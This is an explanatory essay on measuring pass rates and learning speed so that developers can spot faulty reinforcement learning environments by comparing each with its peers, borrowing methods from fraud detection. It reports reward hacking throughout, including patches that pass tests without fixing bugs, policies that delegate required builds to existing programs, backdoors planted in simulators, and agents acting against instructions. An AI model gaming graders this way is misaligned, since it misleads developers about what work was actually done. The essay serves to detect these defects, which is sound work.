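# Comparing reinforcement learning environments with their peers using outlier methods from fraud detection

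## What is compared, and why fraud detection offers a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of large language models do this in environments, which are software settings where the model can act and a program can grade what it did. A single training run may use well over a hundred environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model on 147. Some environments are faulty, and models trained on them learn the wrong behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that when AI agents took real-world actions against instructions in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their training environments as one cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pausing the use of higher-risk environments on pre-release models for several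 weeks.

Finding faulty reinforcement learning environments by hand is slow. Card issuers and health insurers have a similar problem finding fraud, and one of their methods is to look for accounts or doctors that behave differently from comparable ones. The same method might identify environments that deserve a closer look.

### How a model learns from an environment

In an early 2026 survey of the industry for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe a common case in which the model receives a code repository with a bug. The environment supplies the operating system, the files and the editing tools. The task is the instruction to fix that bug, and the grader is the test suite that runs at the end. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the grade. The policy is the model at a given point in training, and the pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the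 grader accepts.

Training works by comparing rollouts of the same task. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, the policy attempts a task several times and each attempt receives an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of that attempt, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the group has 16 attempts, the size Zarov and colleagues used, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If four attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16. A developer wants this when the one success is honest, but if the attempt passed by cheating, the algorithm reinforces the cheating as strongly as it can.

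If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. Zarov and colleagues drop such groups, which are more common when the pass rate is low. For a task with pass rate p, a group of K attempts contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. If the policy passes a task 2% of the time, a group of 16 is usable only about 28% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time.

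Developers therefore measure pass rates anyway, to choose what to train on. *LegoEnv* (2026) selected 1,516 environments, including 220 that a teacher model had never solved, which were kept for exploration. The teacher had solved each of the others in one to six of eight attempts. This kind of filter matters when looking for defects because it discards environments the teacher solved nearly every time, including any that were easy only because their graders were lax.

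### One word, several sizes

People in the field use "environment" loosely. Barber and Denain found that in coding it often means one container with one task. For a simulated spreadsheet, it may mean hundreds of tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploits in 409 environments, or 22% of 1,860 audited tasks, so it counts each task as an environment. Zarov and colleagues have 147 environments, which contain 2,201,439 tasks in total. In *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), the environment is only the application, its state and the possible actions. The tasks and the grader are separate, and all of these together make a "world".

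Here, an environment is a setting in which a model acts and is graded. It includes the grader and may hold one task or many. It is also the unit of comparison, because data on individual tasks can be sparse. Over the whole Avalon-M1 run, the policy attempted 30,509 distinct tasks, a small fraction of those available, and attempted many of them only a few times. Zarov and colleagues judged that too few to estimate a reward trend for each task, so they tracked trends by environment. However, small faults can go unnoticed in a large environment. If 50 of 1,000 tasks become impossible in an environment with a 40% pass rate, the rate falls only to about 38%.

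### Who builds environments, and what buyers want

Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Many environments come from specialist start-ups, from companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, and from the AI developers' own teams, which sometimes work with the software firms that know their product best. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000. Training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, another environment company, of about $2,400 in computing per task.

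Buyers ask first for soundness, meaning that a high reward must show that the model really solved the task. They also care about difficulty, and several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This is about where, by the arithmetic above, groups start to be reliably mixed. A pass rate of zero also raises the worry that the task is impossible. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

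Quality control has not kept up with volume. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks is manageable but supervising them and checking their work is hard, and called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". A researcher at an AI lab complained of many useless website clones, built hastily with AI and full of bugs. These are opinions from a few anonymous insiders, not measurements, but others in the trade describe similar problems. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes environments that crash at random or collapse under light load, and treats a failure rate above 5% as a sign that the environment needs fixing before anyone blames the model. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, say that developers in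 China buy unreliable environments from domestic vendors and assign too few people to check them. They were seeking support for a team to do that checking, so they have a stake in the claim.

### Broken tasks, exploitable graders and planted faults

In a broken task, good work does not earn the reward. The reference answer may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the grader may check something the instructions leave out. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists wrong answer keys, faulty scoring and ambiguity among the ways a test question can be flawed, and all of these occur in training tasks too. Auriel W gives the example of a simulated sales database that returns data that is minutes old. The model acts sensibly on the old data, gets a poor reward, and learns to avoid the correct workflow.

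An exploitable grader errs the other way and rewards work that does not solve the task. A model can then settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which is commonly called "reward hacking", including by NIST, the US standards agency. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this is possible on 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. An attacking model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan compared the behavior of each passing patch with that of the reference fix. One such patch set the required variables only for the exact file names in the test. Wrong patches were accepted on 22.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, and on 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. A grader that is safe against one model can therefore be exploitable by another,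 and in training the attacker is the policy itself, which keeps improving.

A planted fault is one that somebody added on purpose, and an environment that contains one is poisoned. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simulator's developer can implant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, without altering or even seeing the rewards. Its experiments used robot control and Atari games, not language models.

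These defects affect the pass rate differently. A broken task lowers it and may keep it flat no matter how long training continues. An exploitable grader raises it, perhaps abruptly, once the policy finds the exploit. A planted fault may not change the pass rate or its trend, since the attacker described by Rathbun and colleagues aims for a model that does its ordinary job about as well as a clean one.

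A high pass rate is a reason to check whether a task's grader is exploitable, but not a very strong one by itself. Rajan examined the results of 134 systems on the same 49 tasks. The systems passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty, but most of that gap arose because the hackable tasks were ones that models could pass at all. When Rajan pooled three runs of the attacker and compared hackable tasks only with others it could pass, an excess remained (p = 0.014), which Rajan calls real but modest.

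### The logic of unsupervised fraud detection

Fraud analysts have long worked with weak signals of this sort. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reviews their methods and divides them into supervised and unsupervised. Supervised methods learn from past records labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Labelled frauds are scarce, some records labelled legitimate are undetected frauds, and these methods can find only the types of fraud that have already occurred. Criminals also adapt. After the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, money launderers split their deposits into smaller sums.

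An unsupervised method needs no labels. The analyst models normal behaviour and gives every account a suspicion score based on how far it departs from that model. Investigators immediately carry out expensive investigations of the accounts with the highest scores, and watch those with lower but still high scores more closely. Bolton and Hand stress that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud, so investigators use the score only to decide where to look.

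Normal behavior for an account can be defined from its own past or from similar accounts. Bolton and Hand's medical examples rely on comparison with peers. In 1992, Major and Riedinger built a system that compared health insurance cases with the ones they should most resemble, such as those involving people who lived in similar areas. Other researchers sorted the practice profiles of Australian general practitioners into classes from normal to abnormal.

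The review also shows that when fraud is rare, even an accurate method flags mostly legitimate records. Suppose a method correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records it flags will be fraudulent. Environments are an easier case in this respect because defects are common. Suppose one environment in five were defective, and a much cruder method caught 60% of the defective ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. Then 60 of every 100 environments it flagged would be defective.

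Common defects are harder to detect this way, however, because being unusual is a sign of trouble only where most cases are sound. The audit of the Avalon-M1 run found 60 environments that leaked some form of the reference answer to the model. In a peer group where most environments leak the answer, an environment that doesn't leak it is the outlier.

### From accounts to environments

The correspondence runs as follows.

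| Fraud detection | Training environments |
|---|---|
| Card account or medical provider | Environment |
| Transaction or claim | Rollout |
| Medical specialty | Task family, such as fixing bugs in repositories |
| Suspicion score | How far pass rate or learning speed departs from that of peers |
| Investigation of the account | Reading rollouts and checking the grader |

The first weakness of fraud detection as a model is that environments have far fewer peers than card accounts do. Barclaycard handled about 350 million transactions a year when Bolton and Hand wrote, and an analyst with that much data can find thousands of close matches for almost any account. Zarov and colleagues had 147 environments across eight sectors, with eight in professional services and four in industry and infrastructure. Rollouts were plentiful, with 101,000 produced in the last seven steps of their training.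 So a developer can know each environment's pass rate quite precisely and still have only a handful of others to compare it with.

The other difference is that the same policy attempts every environment, whereas cardholders are different people who mostly act independently. Having one policy helps in one way, since a gap between two environments' pass rates cannot come from a difference in who attempted them. But the policy changes with every update, so a pass rate from early in training is not comparable with one from late in training. A skill or trick that the policy learns in one environment can also change its results in others.

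How often the policy visits each environment also changes. Zarov and colleagues sampled an environment more often when its average reward was rising or falling quickly. Under such a rule, the policy would train more on an environment where it had just found an exploit. They were already computing a learning trend for every environment, but they used it to schedule training, and in their account of the audit they don't mention comparing environments with their peers.

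An environment auditor has some advantages over a fraud analyst. Most suppliers are not trying to deceive anyone, so careless work will be far more common than sabotage. Bolton and Hand warn, though, that finding accidental errors is a rather different problem from finding deliberately falsified data, and success at finding errors is little evidence that an auditor can find falsification. An auditor can also rerun a suspect environment as often as the budget allows, whereas a bank cannot repeat a customer's purchase to check it.

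Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that compares training environments with one another by peer group analysis (which follows each case against others that used to behave like it), robust z-scores (distances from the middle of a group, in units that a few extreme cases barely affect) or isolation forests (which score a case by how few random splits separate it from the rest). Applying these methods to training environments is therefore a proposal, supported by separate evidence from fraud detection and from training.

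Some researchers have done similar work on units smaller than a whole environment, such as single rollouts, responses or training episodes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks when it could compare rollouts with one another, and 45% when it judged each alone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Mahalanobis distance, an outlier measure that accounts for correlations between variables, separates reward-hacked responses from ordinary ones. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors on training episodes from 15 environments, mostly games and simulated robots, and found that 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged did involve reward hacking.

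The closest existing work looks for flawed questions in AI benchmarks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) analysed many models' answers to each question in nine benchmarks. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that get a given question right should tend to do well on the rest, so the researchers flagged questions that didn't fit this pattern and had experts review them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. This is encouraging for combining statistical flagging with expert review, but the method needs many different models to take the same test, and a training run has only one model.

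## Measuring pass rate and learning speed comparably

A developer comparing environments needs to know how often the policy passes in each one and how fast that rate is rising. Comparing averages from the training log can be misleading, because environments use different reward scales and the training software chooses which tasks the policy attempts. Two averages can therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with the environments.

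### Why the logged pass rate misleads

Many training runs use a curriculum, a rule that picks tasks according to how well the policy is doing. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped any task once its pass rate reached 90%. Suppose the policy passes half of an environment's tasks 95% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 65%. Once this rule drops the easy half, the logged pass rate falls to 35%, even though the policy is no worse.

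Other rules hold the logged rate steady while the policy improves. The sampler in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) favours tasks whose average return is close to a chosen target, so the logged return will tend to stay near that target while such tasks remain. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) studies methods that give the model varying amounts of help from a teacher. It cautions that their training rewards reflect how easy the curriculum was at each step rather than what the model can do alone, so it compares the methods on a fixed set of problems solved without help.

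A curriculum can even affect environments in the same run differently. For Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues drew every task in an environment once, in random order, before repeating any, and then favoured tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. In an environment with hundreds of thousands of tasks, the policy never reaches the repeats, so the logged pass rate comes from a random sample. The four industry and infrastructure environments had only 199 tasks between them, so repeats can start early and fill the log with tasks that the policy passes about half the time.

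Discarding groups whose attempts all earn the same reward also distorts the measured pass rate if the log omits those groups. For a task with pass rate p and groups of K attempts, the average pass rate among the remaining groups is (p − p^K) / (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K). With groups of 16, a task that the policy passes 2% of the time appears to have a pass rate of 7%. Correcting this afterwards requires a record of the discarded groups. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) could not determine how much each environment had actually contributed to their training because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

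Settings also change during a run. Zarov and colleagues raised the time limit on a rollout from two hours to just over five, which lets the policy collect more reward in a long task even if it has learned nothing. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), lowering the turn limit from 80 to 60 raised the share of episodes that hit it from 42% to 81% over the next ten steps. Reward dipped because the policy cannot submit its work once it runs out of turns. Someone looking only at the reward curve could mistake that dip for a fault in the environment.

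### Running frozen checkpoints on fixed tasks

The developer can fix this by measuring outside training. They save a checkpoint, a copy of the policy's weights at one moment, and run it on tasks drawn at random from each environment before training began. The policy doesn't learn from these rollouts, and every checkpoint attempts the same tasks with the same time limit, sampling settings and grader version. Khatri and colleagues did this with 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, attempting each one 16 times every 100 training steps.

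Doing this for every environment takes a lot of compute. At 640 rollouts per environment, one checkpoint of a run with 147 environments needs about 94,000 rollouts, roughly as many as six or seven of the last steps of Avalon-M1's training. A developer might have enough compute to do this at four or five checkpoints in a run of 200 steps, but not at every step. Between checkpoints, the developer can still use the training log to see when something changed.

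Graders should also stay fixed, but in practice developers repair environments during training (Zarov and colleagues made fixes to 114 environment repositories during their run). After a repair, the developer should rerun earlier checkpoints with the new grader. Otherwise the repair will look like sudden learning or forgetting.

### How precise is a pass rate?

If all rollouts are independent, the standard error of a pass rate p measured over n rollouts is

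SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A pass rate of 31% over 640 rollouts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That would be right for 640 different tasks with one attempt each. With 40 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the error is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The formula then needs an extra factor:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error for 40 tasks with 16 attempts each is 4.3 points. For 160 tasks with four attempts each, it is 2.5 points, with the same number of rollouts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors calculated this way can be more than three times those people usually report. So it is better to use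 rollouts for more tasks than for more attempts at each, as long as the environment has enough tasks.

Using the same tasks at every checkpoint helps when comparing an environment with its own past, since an unusually hard sample is equally hard each time. Comparisons between environments are still subject to the full error.

These formulas are also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using error bars based on the central limit theorem, such as those above, with fewer than a few hundred data points. The problem is clearest when the policy fails all 640 attempts. The formula then gives an error of zero, but even if the attempts are independent, the true pass rate could plausibly be as high as 0.47%. An environment with only 20 tasks is a small sample however many times the policy attempts them, unless the developer cares only about those 20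 tasks.

Percentage points have another drawback, which is that a given difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of successes, while going from 50% to 52% hardly changes it. The logit transform deals with this by replacing p with the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, 50% becomes 0 and 31% becomes −0.80. The step from 2% to 4% is 0.71, about nine times the step from 50% to 52%. The standard error for a pass rate p over n independent rollouts becomes 1 / √(np(1 − p)). With 640 rollouts, that is 0.09 at a pass rate of 31% and 0.28 at 2%. The logit scale spreads out the noise in low pass rates as well as the rates themselves, so any comparison should take each environment's standard error into account.

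The logit of a 0% or 100% pass rate is infinite. A common fix is to add half a pass and half a failure to the counts, which makes the logit finite. But for an environment with no passes, the result depends mostly on how many rollouts the developer ran, so it is better to list such environments separately.

### Rewards that are not pass or fail

Some rewards can be converted directly to pass rates. Khatri and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an average reward of −0.38 is a pass rate of 31%. Other rewards combine the task score with other terms. One environment used by Raj and colleagues rewards the share of instructions the model followed, adds up to 0.3 for writing in the right script, and subtracts up to 0.3 for repetition. The model can raise that reward without following any more instructions, so only the part that measures the task should go into the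 comparison.

For a graded score, such as the profit in a trading simulation, the developer needs two fixed points. One is the score of a trivial policy, which does nothing or always gives the same answer. The other is the score of a reference solution known to be good. The normalised reward is

(score − trivial score) / (reference score − trivial score)

If doing nothing scores 20 and the reference solution scores 120, a rollout that scores 45 gets 0.25. A rollout that beats the reference gets more than 1, and one that does worse than doing nothing gets a negative number.

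The result depends heavily on the trivial score. If it is too low, a useless answer appears to do well, as Zarov and colleagues found in some regression tasks where always predicting the average scored highly. It helps to try several trivial policies and use the best score. The reference score also matters, because a mediocre reference solution inflates every result and one that cheats makes legitimate solutions look poor. The binomial formula does not apply to normalised rewards, so the developer can instead average each task's rollouts and estimate the error from how much those averages vary between tasks.

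Even a well-normalised score can mix the ability to solve a problem with the ability to format the answer. Raj and colleagues studied a model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose by about 35 points over a stage of reinforcement learning. The share of answers in the required box rose from 55% to 92%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed, from 91% to 93%. About 95% of the gain was associated with the increase in boxing. An environment with a strict answer format may therefore show very fast early learning without being faulty, because the model is learning the format. Recording how often the grader finds an answer in the expected form makes this easy to check.

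### Three ways to estimate learning speed

The simplest estimate of learning speed is the change in logit pass rate between two checkpoints, divided by the number of training rollouts between them. Suppose an environment's pass rate goes from 31% to 45% while the policy completes 4,000 training rollouts in it. The logit rises from −0.80 to −0.20, so the learning speed is 0.15 per thousand rollouts. With 640 independent rollouts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the learning speed is about 0.03. With more checkpoints, the developer can fit a straight line through the logits.

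Working in log-odds has some theoretical support. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. When it trains on a single task, the log-odds of picking a sound strategy on another task change by a fixed multiple of the change on the training task. Real training is more complicated, and fitting a straight line hides sudden jumps. Measured speed also depends on the starting point. Rises from 2% to 16% and from 31% to 45% are both 14 points, but the first is nearly four times as large in logits. Any comparison of speeds should therefore include the starting pass rates.

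**A fitted sigmoid.** Khatri and colleagues describe the whole learning curve with an S-shaped function of computing power, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the level at which the curve flattens out. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fitting procedure tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. Over three repeated runs, A varied by at most 0.015. The error margin for B was difficult to estimate.

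It is tempting to treat B as the learning speed, but that would be a mistake. In one of their runs, which trained on mathematics and code together, B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. C_mid was 2,896 GPU-hours for mathematics and 1,675 for code. By 2,000 GPU-hours, according to these curves, the policy had made 55% of its eventual gain in code and only 32% in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues give the slope of the curve at any point:

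dR / d(ln C) = (A − R₀) × B × q × (1 − q)

where q is the fraction of the eventual gain made so far. This slope, taken at the same C for every environment, is a better measure of speed than any single parameter.

A bigger problem is that most environments won't have enough data. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 measurements to fit in their largest run. Cheng and colleagues fitted 200 training steps and found that the sigmoid was often almost indistinguishable from a straight line in ln C. For one coding benchmark, the fitted midpoint was at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the range of the data. The straight line is the safer choice for a short run because it doesn't require guessing where the curve will level off.

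**Momentum.** The third estimate comes from Avalon-M1, where Zarov and colleagues used it to choose which environments to train on. It requires no extra rollouts. At every training step t, the software does the following for each environment:

1. It takes the average reward r_t and subtracts the previous average, r_(t−1).
2. It divides the difference by a running standard deviation of that environment's reward, or by 0.001 if the standard deviation is smaller than that. The running estimate keeps a weight of 0.734 on its past at each step, so it mostly reflects the last few steps.
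3. It limits the result to between −6 and +6. Call this d_t.
4. It updates the momentum: g_t = 0.993 × g_(t−1) + 0.007 × d_t.

The momentum is a slow average of standardised changes, with a memory of about 140 steps. Zarov and colleagues chose the two weights by testing how well they predicted the next reward in trial runs.

The software then samples each environment with a probability proportional to exp(|g| / 0.1), where 0.1 is the temperature. An environment with a momentum of 0.3 gets e², or about 7.4, times as many draws as one with 0.1. If one environment out of 147 had a momentum of 0.3 and all the others had 0.1, it would receive 4.8% of the draws instead of 0.7%. A defect that makes reward rise quickly could increase an environment's share of training by that much. The sampler ignores the sign of the momentum, but the developer should keep the sign when comparing environments.

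However, a gap of 0.2 is hard to reach with these settings. Because of the limit of 6, a single step can add at most 0.042 to the momentum, which raises the sampling probability by a factor of about 1.5. The momentum rises no more than this even if the policy discovers an exploit and the reward jumps to its maximum within one step. Adding 0.2 takes at least five steps at the limit, or a long steady climb. Momentum is therefore good at finding sustained trends but poor at finding the abrupt rises that some exploits cause.

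Dividing by the standard deviation makes environments with different reward scales comparable, but it also makes an environment with less noisy rewards seem to learn faster than a noisier one with the same improvement. Each Avalon-M1 step had between 200 and 900 groups of rollouts, or about one to six per environment on average, so the noise was probably large. An environment that the sampler visits more often has a steadier average, and therefore a higher momentum for the same rise in reward. Because momentum is calculated from logged rewards, it also has all the problems of the logged pass rate.

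The change in logit pass rate between frozen checkpoints is the best default for comparing environments. It has a clear unit and a known error, and it works with two measurements. Momentum is a useful early signal that takes no extra work to collect, and the developer can use it to decide where to run an extra checkpoint.

### Choosing the clock

Learning speed also depends on the unit the developer divides by. The obvious choices are training steps, rollouts in the environment itself, and compute.

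Measuring learning speed in training steps means that all environments are compared on the same policy at each step. But the sampler doesn't choose environments equally often, so one may seem faster to learn only because the policy trained on it more. This effect is self-reinforcing with a sampler like Avalon-M1's.

Counting rollouts in the environment corrects for this, but it doesn't account for what the policy learns elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained one model only on mathematics, and its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, while its score on a test of tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. The pass rate in an environment can therefore rise without any rollouts there, and dividing the gain by a very small number of rollouts would make learning look extraordinarily fast. The result also depends on whether we count all rollouts or only those that contributed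 to an update. The second number may be much smaller in a hard environment, where most groups contain no successes.

Computation is the natural measure to plot learning against when planning budgets. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* counts the operations used for both the rollouts and the updates. Computation is less suitable for detecting defects, because an environment with long rollouts will look slow even if the policy learns a lot from each one.

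The fitted parameters depend on the unit used to measure training. When Cheng and colleagues switched from GPU-hours to training steps for the same run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench fell from 48.5% to 38.0% and B rose from 0.59 to 1.44, though their broader conclusions stayed the same. It is sensible to measure speed per thousand rollouts in the environment and to record the training steps at which the measurement began and ended. The starting step matters most for environments added late, as some were in Avalon-M1, because the policy has already learned a good deal by then.

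### Cheap extra measures

The same rollouts yield other numbers at almost no cost, and some of them reveal things that the pass rate hides.

One measure is the share of rollouts that end at the most common exact score. In an environment with graded rewards, honest attempts usually get a range of scores, so a large cluster at one score often means that some constant answer receives it. Zarov and colleagues looked for such clusters in their audits. The measure is useless when the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

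Another measure is the share of task groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. For a pass-or-fail task, the expected share is one minus the chance that a group has both passes and failures. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 10%, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives it as 43%. Comparing the expected share with the real one can reveal differences between environments with the same pass rate. Suppose two environments both have a pass rate of 50%. In the first, the policy passes every task about half the time, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be uniform. In the second, half of the tasks are trivial and the other half are impossible, so every group will be uniform, and many of the tasks may be broken.

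Graded rewards need a small tolerance here, because they can be nearly equal without being identical. In one environment that Raj and colleagues used, the standard deviation of rewards was below 0.05 in 44% of groups.

Rollout length is the third measure. If length falls suddenly while reward rises, the policy may have found a shortcut, but it may just as easily have become more efficient. In *BuggyMLE*, episodes became shorter after the turn limit changed, while the score on held-out tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.63. The share of rollouts that reach the limit is also worth recording because it helps separate hard environments from those that give the policy too little time.

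### When the measurement itself is wrong

All of these numbers assume that the training software received what the environment sent, which isn't always true. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists real faults of this kind that raised no error. Version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library for reinforcement learning environments, could drop the first reward of nearly every episode from its statistics in one of its modes. A version of RLlib, a training library, recorded the reward of one agent where it should have added up several.

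Gou and Lu tested whether ordinary checks would detect faulty training data. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted observations, actions, rewards or episode endings as these passed between the environment and the trainer. When they corrupted up to 10% of the values, requiring a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, and comparing the final reward with that of ten sound runs caught at most 21%. Testing the finished policies in a clean environment helped little. Of 728 faulty runs that had passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below those from sound runs.

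In the most extreme case, a fault replaced every reward with zero. On a task where zero is the best possible score, the log therefore showed perfect performance, although the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

Gou and Lu detected faults by keeping two records of every step, one beside the environment and one beside the trainer, and comparing them. This caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they tried it, and added a median of 3% to the training time on one of the tasks. Faults in the trainer's own log need a different check, which is to count episodes and rewards at the environment and compare the totals with the log.

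The effect of such a fault on a comparison between environments depends on how many of them share it. If only one environment uses a faulty connector, it will stand out from its peers, and investigators may waste time looking for a flaw in its tasks. If all the peers use the same connector, none will stand out, even though all their measurements are wrong. Using a frozen checkpoint does not avoid the fault if its rollouts pass through the same software.

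Crashes can also distort the pass rate. If 10% of rollouts crash and the software records each one as a failure, a pass rate of 40% becomes 36%. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros do more than add noise, because they tend to follow particular kinds of behaviour and the policy learns from them as if they were real results. The developer should therefore log crashes separately from failures and report the crash rate separately from the pass rate.

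Gou and Lu's experiments used small simulated tasks and a single training program, so the percentages may be quite different for language models. Comparing the two records should be easier to apply to them, because it directly tests whether the trainer received what the environment sent.

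## Choosing peers when task families are mixed

A developer who has measured every environment in the same way still has to decide which ones to compare. The obvious choice is environments of the same declared kind. Zarov and colleagues, for instance, sorted the 147 environments behind Avalon-M1 by sector of the economy:

| Sector | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software & IT | 48 | 91,483 |
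| Science & Education | 22 | 1,864,593 |
| Financial Services | 21 | 10,116 |
| Life Sciences & Healthcare | 16 | 20,552 |
| Information & Media | 15 | 198,425 |
| Recreation & Games | 13 | 5,452 |
| Professional Services | 8 | 10,619 |
| Industrials & Infrastructure | 4 | 199 |

These sectors show how varied the training mix was, but they would make poor peer groups. "Software & IT" ranges from repairing a bug in an existing repository to writing a C compiler, a SQL engine or a Prolog interpreter from scratch. A repair may change only a few lines, while a compiler takes thousands of new ones, so there is no reason to expect similar pass rates. A repair also usually passes or fails, while a long build can earn partial credit for the share of tests it passes, so the developer has to put their rewards on one scale before comparing them.

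### How a mixed family hides an outlier

In an invented example, a family contains 14 software environments, with pass rates from one frozen checkpoint. In each environment, a pass means that every hidden test succeeded.

| Kind of task | Pass rates (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (nine environments) | 19, 24, 25, 27, 30, 31, 33, 34, 38 |
| Building from scratch (five environments) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 24 |

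The median of all 14 environments is 24.5%, so the build environment at 24% looks typical. An auditor who ranked the family by distance from the median would start with the builds at 2, 3, 4 and 5%, which may just be hard, and would check the one at 24% last.

The 24% environment looks very different when compared only with the other four builds, which have a median pass rate of 3.5%. Its odds of a pass are almost nine times the odds at that median. Its logit is −1.15, while the other four average −3.37.

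The reason may be innocent, such as a much smaller program to build, or the policy may have found a way to avoid building anything. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, a database server supposedly written in Rust started a Python program that did the work. In another, a C compiler written by the policy produced programs that called gcc, an existing compiler. Zarov and colleagues fixed this sort of delegation in 15 environments.

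### Declared labels, and what happened to eye doctors

The easiest way to define peers is to group environments by the label that the supplier or developer gave them. These groups are easy to understand, and the labels exist before anyone has seen a pass rate.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, compares doctors in this way. ACAAI's *Billing how do your claims compare to other allergists* describes reports that compared each allergist's 2019 claims with those of allergists in the same state or specialty and across the country. Hospitals and other facilities have received a similar report, called PEPPER, which compares each one with its state, its Medicare jurisdiction and the nation (SDAHO, *Free PEPPER Comparative Billing Report*, 2019). Palmetto GBA, a Medicare contractor, still ranks providers against national peers (*Comparative Billing Reports*,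 2026), and CMS has announced a relaunch of PEPPER for all types of facility (*MLN Connects Newsletter*, 2026). For prescriptions, Medicare flags doctors in the top quarter for their specialty and state, according to *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*.

Comparing doctors within a specialty can mislead when the specialty contains several kinds of doctor. In April 2015 a Medicare contractor sent letters to ophthalmologists who billed for certain services significantly more than their peers. One measure was the share of eye examinations billed as comprehensive rather than intermediate. Retina Today's *Comparative Billing Reports*, by the billing consultant Riva Lee Asbell, explains why many retina specialists received these letters. Medicare had only one specialty code for all ophthalmologists. Patients usually come to a retina specialist by referral,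 with a problem that needs a comprehensive examination, so almost every first visit is comprehensive, which is normal for retina specialists but unusual for ophthalmologists as a whole.

The contractor had used a chi-square test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. The test could not reveal the contractor's mistake, because the difference was real. More data would only have made the contractor more confident in the wrong comparison. A developer who compares an environment with the wrong peers has the same problem, even with 6,400 rollouts instead of 640.

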